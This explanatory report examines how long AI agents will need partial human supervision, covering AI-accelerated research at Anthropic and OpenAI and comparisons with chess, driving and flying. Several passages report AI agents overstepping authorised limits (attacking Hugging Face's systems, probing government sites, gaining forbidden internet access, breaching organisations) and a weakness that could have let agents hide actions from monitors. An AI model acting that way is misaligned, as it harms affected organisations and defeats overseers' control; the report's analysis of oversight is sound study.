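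AI review may also make the remaining human review worse. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes the AI and the person as two filters in a row. People pay less attention to what they have handed to a machine, so a doctor is unlikely to notice a finding that the AI left out. A quarter of the developers in the code review survey used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. This saves a lot of time, but if the AI overlooks a dangerous change, the developer may never look at it.

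### When companies take autonomy back

Companies can also reduce an agent's autonomy, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and Ghosh work, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents took part, out of about 1,200 that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. That was far too late for supervision by exception, which depends on somebody noticing a problem in time to step in.

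Condon (2026) reports more cases in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Agents searching federal websites over the summer reportedly went beyond what people had asked of them. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI disclosed these incidents on 25 September and announced within hours that it was pausing the training of its latest models for the second time in three months.

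OpenAI has said it paused training because a research model had gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It must have begun around 20 September, before the disclosure, so the government sites probably weren't the reason. Around the same time, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

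In a similar case, Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon quotes it. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut agents down. On 1 October, it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of the models, but barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

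OpenAI itself decided when its conditions had been met. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

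An 11-day pause is less than a tenth of a four-month doubling time, so such short pauses barely affect forecasts of when agents will be able to work alone. Restrictions that stay in place afterwards matter more. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, so agents could alternate between more and less autonomy for some time, even as their abilities grow.

Companies that use agents may have become more cautious too. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests but no human review, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20%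 to 42%.

The surveys were small and unrepresentative. August's had 140 respondents, all self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members, and 16% of them worked for organisations without autonomous agents. July's respondents were a separate group. August's group included more people with the final say on buying AI, but trust also fell among those people, from 88% to 61%. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled in the same month, from 31% to 59%. Organisations rarely adopt tools that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in other ways, and the real drop in trust may be smaller than 19 points.

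Plumb notes that the data doesn't show why respondents became more cautious. They had good reason to, since 61% of those whose organisations test AI before using it had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. But the share who expected human review to be the reliability investment that grew most over the next year hardly changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August. If these companies insist on human approval without hiring more reviewers, they will face the same shortage of reviewers as the company that He and colleagues studied, and much of the approval may be just as cursory.

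## Whether AI systems doing AI research will shorten the period

AI companies use their agents to help build the next generation of agents. If this speeds up research, better agents arrive sooner, need less supervision and speed up the research again. Estimates that assume a steady four months per doubling would then put the end of partial autonomy too late. Cotra's forecast that AI research would go from parity to supremacy in about a year depends on this kind of feedback loop.

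### What keeps the loop going

Suppose a researcher has an idea for a better training method. Writing the code to test it used to take her a week, but now an agent writes it overnight. She tests more ideas each month and finds more that work, and her company uses the best ones to train its next model. She can give that model bigger jobs and check on it less often, so she has time to test even more ideas.

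All of this can happen and the loop can still peter out, because research gets harder as people use up the easy improvements. Suppose the next doubling of agents' capability needs $d$ times as much research as the last one, and the better agents let the company do $r$ times as much research per month. Then

$$T_{\text{next}} = T_{\text{last}} \times \frac{d}{r}$$

where $T$ is the time a doubling takes. Say that the last doubling took 12 months and $d$ is 1.5. If $r$ is 2, the next doubling takes 9 months and the one after that less than 7. The waits shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into 48 months, although in practice something else would run out first. If $r$ is only 1.2, the next doubling takes 15 months and the one after that almost 19. Agents are speeding up research in both cases, but the loop sustains itself only when $r$ is greater than $d$.

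In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors estimated that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough, meaning roughly that $r$ was still below $d$. Progress can still be fast because companies also keep adding staff and computing power. The loop works only while the company keeps it running, so a training pause like OpenAI's in September interrupts it until training resumes.

### The slowest human step

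The value of $r$ depends heavily on the work that agents can't do. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and $s$ is how many times faster that share becomes. If 80% of the work becomes ten times faster and the other 20% doesn't change, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster.

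| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If agents do 80% of the work, making them 100 times as fast as humans instead of 10 times raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping them at 10 times and giving them half of the remaining human work raises it more, to 5.3.

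As AI speeds up the rest of the work, companies have a growing reason to drop human checks. In the 80% example, the fifth of the work that people do ends up taking 71% of the time. A review that used to take 2% of the total time now takes 7%, even though the reviewer is no slower. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

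Both people and limited computing power slow AI research. An agent may write an experiment in minutes, but running it can still take days on thousands of processors, and a company has a limited number of them.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which it probably won't. When code takes less time to write, researchers write more of it. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has inferred how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers from how much code they produce. If coding used to take half of their time, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double the output of code. A bigger increase means that AI has also sped up the other work, or that people now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. The second possibility makes the inference less reliable, since extra code may add little to research.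 Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

### What it means for Claude to lead

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's research AI does, based on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels and gives the figures for August.

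| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research work |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task, under close human direction | more than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution | none |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. That share has since risen sharply, but AL4 is still partial autonomy because a person supervises. Claude could lead all of the work without reaching full task autonomy on any task.

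The measurements are also rough. Anthropic compiled them from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. For example, the Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's freelance work as people did. A consistently generous rater would inflate both the February and August figures, so the direction of change is more believable than the 26%.

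Two measurements aren't enough to show where the trend is heading. If the February share was 1%, a straight-line rise in the index would have Claude leading all of the work by early 2028, while an S-shaped curve would have it leading 90% by February 2027. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, falls between the two. It has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year. The forecast of near-full automation goes much further beyond the data, because Claude hasn't reached AL5 in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

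The index doesn't measure speed, but Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the speedup it implies. If the 26% took no human time and nothing else got faster, research would be 1.35 times as fast as without AI. But people spend time supervising that 26%, and AI also speeds up much of the rest.

### Has Anthropic's research sped up?

METR tried to answer this directly by examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 key staff between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic combines benchmark scores into a single index of model capability, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, METR itself estimates that the pace of progress has doubled relative to March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or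 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues reached the same figure.

This helps to reconcile METR's report with Anthropic's statement in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace, since the overall pace may have roughly doubled while AI's part in it fell short of a doubling. But the same calculation with METR's wider range gives a factor of 1.2 to 2.6, so AI may well have doubled the pace by October. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks its findings mean that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.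 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stands against that policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The true acceleration may be smaller. Infobae reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Mowshowitz points out that the data including unreleased models don't fit a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, in an otherwise unchanged trend, though outsiders could argue for that from the released models alone. The inclusion of unreleased models is also why METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, so the difference isn't a sign of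 further acceleration.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing the survey's sample size and framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

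Even so, a 12-fold gain for individuals and a 1.7-fold gain for the company can both be true. Under Amdahl's law, both would occur if AI made about 45% of the work 12 times faster and did not speed up the rest, which would include choosing what to research, waiting for experiments and agreeing on what the results mean.

METR was told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. So the loop appears to be running at Anthropic with people still in it. This doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because the speed-up would have to keep growing and METR has measured it over only one year.

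### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI measures its progress against two milestones. In September, it claimed in *Research acceleration* to have reached the first, an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The intern is therefore only partly autonomous. OpenAI wants to reach the second milestone, an automated AI researcher, by March 2028.

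In OpenAI's results on its researchers' real tasks, agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) treats the results as flat, but a rise of that size is hard to call flat. Flat results would be a serious problem for the feedback loop, because agents that get no better at a company's research can't speed it up further.

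Whether that is enough to matter depends on how long it takes to check the agents' work. Suppose all of OpenAI's research consisted of such tasks, and agents did the ones they could instantly but gave no help with the rest. If nobody had to check their work, research would have been 1.15 times as fast in March and 1.54 times as fast in October. Now suppose a researcher must check every attempt, which takes a fifth as long as doing the task herself, and must redo every failure. Using agents on everything would have taken her 7% longer than working alone in March, but would have made her about 18% faster in October.

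Researchers can do better than this by giving agents only the tasks they are likely to finish. Still, the example shows that unreliable agents use up the time of the people whose work they are supposed to speed up. Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew slowly, therefore matters for the loop as well as for unattended work.

### Why experts read the same evidence differently

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on automated AI research in July 2025, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found that participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. They describe four pictures:

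- *Explosion*: AI takes over more and more of the research, and the gains compound from 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold. Faster progress soon removes any bottleneck.
- *Fizzle*: AI takes over more and more of the research, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next, so capabilities level off.
- *Amdahl's law*: AI takes over some activities, such as coding, but not others, such as devising whole research programmes. The remaining human work limits the pace.
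- *Expanding pie*: as AI takes over old tasks, researchers find that progress requires new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, but people stay central to it.

If AI systems doing AI research cause an intelligence explosion, partial autonomy ends early in it. If the tasks that still need people limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes, or if the amount of work to be done keeps growing, partial autonomy could last indefinitely, even in the companies with the best agents.

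Each side can also explain away evidence against it. In one of Toner and colleagues' examples, an agent is bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees a limit on its general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees poor software that will soon improve. If agents take over more research tasks each year, a sceptic can say that those tasks were the easiest to describe and check, and that progress will stop when such tasks run out.

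The 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in METR's report could be an early stage of explosive growth, or it could be most of the way to a ceiling of 2, which is the limit Amdahl's law gives when AI can help with half of the work. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. That counts against a low ceiling, but METR isn't confident in this finding because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

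Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly agents progress from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas, and finally to setting direction. Agents have improved fast at the earlier skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024, and had practically mastered it 15 months later. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected show that agents are much weaker at the later skills. Toner and colleagues know of no benchmark for having ideas or setting direction, and warn that there may be little sign of progress in either until shortly before full automation. The lack of such signs today therefore doesn't show that full automation is far off.

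### What outsiders would need to see

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that could help. Several are about the *oversight gap*, their term for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because agents leave detailed logs and free people to read them. It could also widen the gap by producing more work to review while reviewers become less familiar with the details.

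How researchers spend their time is probably the most useful of these metrics for estimating when partial autonomy will end. If they spend more and more time checking agents' work, review is the slow step, and better automatic checks could remove that bottleneck. If they keep moving to kinds of work that didn't exist a year earlier, the expanding pie view looks right. Anthropic's automation index can't distinguish these two cases.

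Chan and colleagues also want companies to review past work to find out how often people missed errors that AI had introduced. Anthropic has published related but less informative figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. Each week, a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts after the fact, and people saw about 50 of those.

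These figures show that AI already does most of the monitoring of research agents at Anthropic, but not how well it does so. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do.

Companies may not want to publish such data. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's report partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster. Chan and colleagues instead propose confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so some outside check is clearly needed.

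### Supervision in other kinds of work

Faster AI research would bring better agents to hospitals and accounting firms only if skill at AI research carried over to the work done there. Some participants in the CSET workshop thought it obviously would. Others expected each new field to need its own costly data, which AI companies have for their own research but not for most other jobs.

The disagreement is partly about *sample efficiency*, meaning how few examples an AI system needs to learn a new task. An agent that could learn a firm's bookkeeping from a dozen past cases would spread quickly, but if it needed a hundred thousand, somebody would have to collect them first. The disagreement is also about how much a field relies on trial and error in the real world, where each experiment must finish before anyone can design the next. AI companies may be able to replace some of that experience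 with simulations, though a spreadsheet is much easier to simulate than a patient's recovery. One workshop participant from a frontier company had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments for training models, far more than he could have made himself.

Even if the skills carry over completely, faster research shortens only part of the wait. If horizons doubled every two months instead of four, the earlier estimate of 26 to 31 months until an agent can do a day's work with 99% reliability would fall to 13 to 16 months. But employers would still need just as long to test the agent on high-stakes tasks afterward.

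In regulated work, the fixed part is much larger. Suppose a hospital system needs two more years of model improvement and then three years of trials and approval. Doubling the pace of AI research would cut the total from five years to four, and a tenfold increase would cut it only to 3.2. Better AI might also shorten the trials, for instance by finding suitable patients sooner, but a one-year follow-up would still take a year. Faster research also doesn't affect checks that exist for reasons other than reliability, such as the human corroboration that California will require before some dismissals.

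## How long partial automation lasted in chess, driving and flying

Chess, driving and flying have all reached a stage where machines do most of the work but people stay involved. Chess has left that stage, driving has left it in some places, and flying is still in it. This section covers when machines first did most of the work in each field, whether and when people stopped being needed, and what caused the delay.

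### Chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. Kasparov then had the idea of letting players consult a computer during the game. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov played the first such match in León, Spain, each using a chess program, and drew 3–3. A team of a human and a computer became known as a *centaur*.

In 2005 organisers began a series of online "freestyle" tournaments that allowed any mix of people and programs. Grandmasters entered the first one, but two amateurs who were expert with chess software won it under the name ZackS. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) helps explain their success. It says the person in a centaur decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed about a position, and usually didn't add chess judgement.

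The best measurement of how much people added comes from *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. He used a stronger program from 2013 to judge the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top 100 places. The freestyle teams took 85 when performances were ranked by how often their moves matched the judging program's, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their errors.

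So even in those years the evidence that people helped is mixed. Error size seems to be a better measure of playing strength than move-matching, since a team that consults several programs will tend to pick the moves that programs agree on. But the computers with the smallest errors played in test matches with longer time limits than the freestyle games, and the extra time probably reduced their errors.

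Centaurs, teams of a person and a program, had lost their advantage over programs alone by 2017 at the latest, at least in games that last a few hours. In a freestyle tournament that year, a program playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. Kasparov still thought a centaur with a good operator could beat the best computers, but this was his opinion rather than a result. Marginal Revolution reports that by 2024 a program had also taken over choosing between programs. People may have stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* describes players and programs researching openings together, though ChessBase sells the databases they use.

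If human help stopped making chess programs stronger sometime between 2008 and 2017, partial automation lasted 11 to 20 years after Deep Blue. But Deep Blue was a specialised machine, and programs on ordinary computers didn't win decisive matches against top players until 2005 and 2006. Counting from those matches, partial automation lasted about 2 to 12 years. In Cotra's terms, this is the time from parity to supremacy, which she expects to take about a year in AI research. Her reason for expecting such a short gap doesn't apply to chess, because chess programs didn't write better chess programs.

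Only the programs' own weaknesses delayed full automation in chess, which lacked three obstacles that most work has. Nobody needed a licence to let a computer play alone, a bad move hurt nobody, and the result was clear within hours.

### Driving

Karpathy traces self-driving demonstrations back to the 1980s, including a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, and Karpathy had his perfect ride in about 2014. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). That was 11 years after the project began and about six years after Karpathy's ride.

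Full autonomy then came place by place. Waymo served five metropolitan areas in November 2025 and 15 a year later, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), though CNN counted 13. Its cars stay inside a mapped boundary in each area. The Las Vegas service area covers 24 square miles, according to Waymo's blog, and in October the company added nearly 250 square miles across five other cities.

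Waymo's service grew fast once its cars worked without drivers. Paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*), doubling about every seven months. Waymo hasn't announced a higher figure since, but its cars were driving 6 million miles a week by late November, up from 3.9 million in the spring, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026). After 17 years, the fleet had reached only 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

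Freeways took longer to automate than city streets. Waymo had wanted to drive on them since 2009 but offered its first public freeway rides only in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Waymo suspended the rides in May 2026 because its cars kept entering construction zones, and resumed them in July after changing the software, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

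California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere else. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that service on city streets continues and that freeway tests go on with a specialist behind the wheel. Freeway driving has therefore gone back to partial autonomy. Waymo was still working on a fix when it filed a recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

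Even on city streets, driverless cars sometimes need human help. A Waymo car that can't tell which lane to take can stop and contact a remote worker, who picks the lane or draws a path for it. Waymo discloses little about how often this happens. Karpathy suspects that companies have mostly moved the person out of passengers' sight, though he admits he doesn't know Waymo's system. Unlike a driver, the remote worker doesn't have to watch the road and catch mistakes, because the car detects that it is stuck and stops by itself. But some trips wouldn't finish if nobody answered, so those trips fall short of full task autonomy.

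Waymo's dates are close to a best case for driving, because it is the most successful company in a field that many others have left. General Motors closed its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024, a year after it had about 600 cars in San Francisco, Texas and Arizona. GM moved what remained into driver-assistance features, which need an attentive driver. Uber, Lyft and Apple had already given up their own projects. Tesla has launched its Cybercab in Austin, but federal regulators opened an investigation a day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

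### Did each nine take the same effort?

Karpathy's "march of nines" implies that each tenfold cut in failures takes the same amount of work. Cars that no longer have a safety driver have no takeovers to count, so crash data is a better way to test this for them.

Waymo reports that in 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury. It estimates that this meant 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with about one every 260,000 miles for human drivers. These are the company's own figures for five metropolitan areas, but the gap is so large that a fair amount of error would not eliminate it.

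In November 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If we take both of its figures at face value, its crash rate fell from 9% of the human rate to 5% in the ten months between the two announcements. That is about a quarter of a nine, so at that pace a full nine, meaning a tenfold reduction, would take a little over three years. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years at Tesla took 20 to 30 months each, which is faster but not drastically so.

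This agreement doesn't mean much, because the pace of improvement depends on which crashes we count. For crashes that injured pedestrians, Waymo's figure went from 92% fewer to 93% fewer over the same period. At that pace, a nine would take about 14 years. Both figures are also averages over all the miles driven so far, so they don't show how well the newest software does, and serious crashes are so rare that a few more or fewer would change the result. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, so we can be fairly confident that it is improving. But no public data shows how much engineering each improvement took, so Karpathy's claim about equal effort is still an impression from experience.

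Waymo's record in 2026 also suggests that nines of reliability are a poor way to describe the remaining work. Its cars still had trouble with construction zones in November, six months after it first suspended freeway rides to fix the problem. Federal investigators are asking whether Waymo's fix for school buses worked, since most of the known cases of its cars illegally passing a stopped bus happened after the software update meant to prevent it. These look like separate problems that each need their own solution, and some remain after several attempts to fix them. Despite Waymo's good average record, and although nobody had been hurt in the construction zones, California judged its freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because one kind of failure kept recurring.

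### Flying

Aircraft have had autopilots for about a century, and machines have done most of the flying in cruise for decades. Automation has removed some of the crew. In the 1950s a cockpit held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. The captain and co-pilot remain, even though an Airbus A350 has taxied, taken off and landed by itself while its pilots held their hands over the controls.

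In 2017 the aircraft manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, to look into flying with one pilot. Airbus expected some of its aircraft to have the necessary technology by 2025. A more modest version would leave one pilot in charge during cruise while the other slept for up to two and a half hours at a time. A study commissioned by EASA found in June 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots awake and at the controls.

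Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, give several reasons:

- If a pilot falls ill, a colleague notices within about 90 seconds on average. Cameras and heart monitors are slower and less accurate, especially when the pilot is confused rather than unconscious.
- Two pilots check each other's decisions. In one simulator test, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it only when the second pilot came back.
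- A pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for as long as 35 minutes. Most pilots in the simulator struggled to stay out of decisions for even the 15 minutes that the procedure required.
- Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks, and a pilot flying alone can't leave the seat.

The study doesn't prove that one pilot would be dangerous. Rutten and colleagues could judge only current cockpits because the manufacturers hadn't shared details of the systems they plan to build. In their simulator tests, which involved few pilots, being woken early didn't measurably worsen the crew's performance. But the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to remove a pilot, and EASA has now increased it by requiring that any new "smart cockpit" first be proven beneficial in ordinary flights with two pilots.

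The US Federal Aviation Administration also moved towards two pilots this year, when in September it stopped letting one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of other single-pilot Cessna jets. The agency had also found falsified training records, so the lack of a second pilot may not explain the whole difference.

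Rutten and colleagues expect one-pilot cruising to bring airlines little economic benefit unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts, and they saw no sign that regulators would. A crash is extremely expensive. If a second pilot adds \$1,000 to the cost of a flight and a crash costs \$1 billion, having a second pilot pays for itself by preventing one crash in every million flights.

Most of the problems in the study arise because the one remaining pilot can fall asleep, fall ill or need the toilet. An aircraft with no pilots would avoid these problems, but it would need to handle every emergency alone. Flying with one pilot could therefore be less safe than flying with two or, eventually, with a good enough machine and no pilots. This may be one reason why flying has kept two pilots for so long, since regulators want evidence from each step before they allow the next.

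### How far the comparison carries over

| | Machines did most of the work | People stopped being needed | Time taken | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | between 2008 and 2017 | 11 to 20 years | programs' remaining weaknesses |
| Driving, first city | about 2014 | 2020, apart from remote help | about 6 years | rare situations and proof of safety |
| Driving, everywhere | about 2014 | not yet | 12 years so far | the same, plus permits, vehicles and local work |
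| Flying | decades ago, in cruise | not yet | decades so far | cost of a crash and burden of proof |

Three famous cases can't establish a typical duration, and the dates used here depend on judgement. Karpathy's ride in 2014, for example, was a single demonstration. The causes of the delays are more useful than their lengths, because we can ask which causes also apply to AI agents.

AI agents should mostly avoid the slow city-by-city spread of driverless cars. Waymo has to buy vehicles, build local facilities and get permits, so it doesn't expect its first riders in Toronto until 2028. An AI company can give a new agent to all its customers on the same day. But the six years between Karpathy's perfect ride and the Phoenix service came before any of that expansion, and copying an agent doesn't by itself remove its rare failures.

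Running many copies helps to find rare problems. Waymo's fleet drives 6 million miles a week, so it will meet a problem that occurs once in 10 million miles about every 12 days. An agent that does a million tasks a day would meet a one-in-a-million failure about once a day, though someone would have to recognise it as a failure. But copies also fail in the same way. Three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone, and an agent with a flaw will repeat the same mistake for every customer until its developer finds a fix. Waymo can quickly update its whole fleet's software, but its trouble with school buses shows that an update doesn't always fix the problem.

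Agents have a clearer advantage where people can undo their errors. A company can let an agent work unsupervised on a copy of its accounts for a month and then compare the results with the real accounts. No airline can run such a test with passengers aboard, which is partly why EASA wants years of experience with two pilots first. Automatic checks also make some agent work much more like chess, because developers can run millions of trials and immediately find out which succeeded.

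The limits of an agent's work are harder to draw than Waymo's service areas. Waymo can keep its cars inside a mapped boundary, so it only has to make them reliable on those streets. A company can restrict an agent to certain tools or accounts, but this limits what the agent can do, not what it may encounter. An agent that answers email may get a routine invoice, a legal threat and a message from a fraudster in the same hour. It also has to recognise when it can't handle a case, as a Waymo car does when it stops to ask about a lane. Most models did badly at this in the Princeton group's customer service tests.

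### Which agent work resembles which case

Programming with thorough tests is the agent work most like chess. The agent gets quick and reliable feedback, mistakes do little harm before release, and no regulator requires a person to be involved. After agents become better programmers than people, people will probably still improve the results for a while, mainly by choosing between the agents' attempts, and then stop adding anything. This period could be shorter than it was in chess if agents also speed up their own development. It could also be longer, because a program can pass every test and still not be what the customer wanted, whereas the rules of chess define winning exactly.

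Customer service, bookkeeping and other routine office work look more like city driving. The tasks repeat, a company can start with a narrow set of them, and a rare failure can be costly but not catastrophic. Partial autonomy would then end for one type of case after another, while a small remote staff handled whatever the agents couldn't. The first types of case could reach full autonomy faster than Waymo did in Phoenix, because a company can reverse mistakes such as a wrong refund. The freeway ban shows that autonomy in one area doesn't guarantee it in the next, and that companies or regulators may withdraw it.

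Medical treatment, control of power stations and very large payments have more in common with flying. The existing systems are fairly safe, a person costs little compared with the worst failure, and an operator would need a very long record to show that an agent prevents rare disasters. Agents may do nearly all of this work while two people still supervise them. As in the cockpit, cutting supervisors from two to one could reduce safety more than it appears to, because supervisors also catch each other's mistakes.

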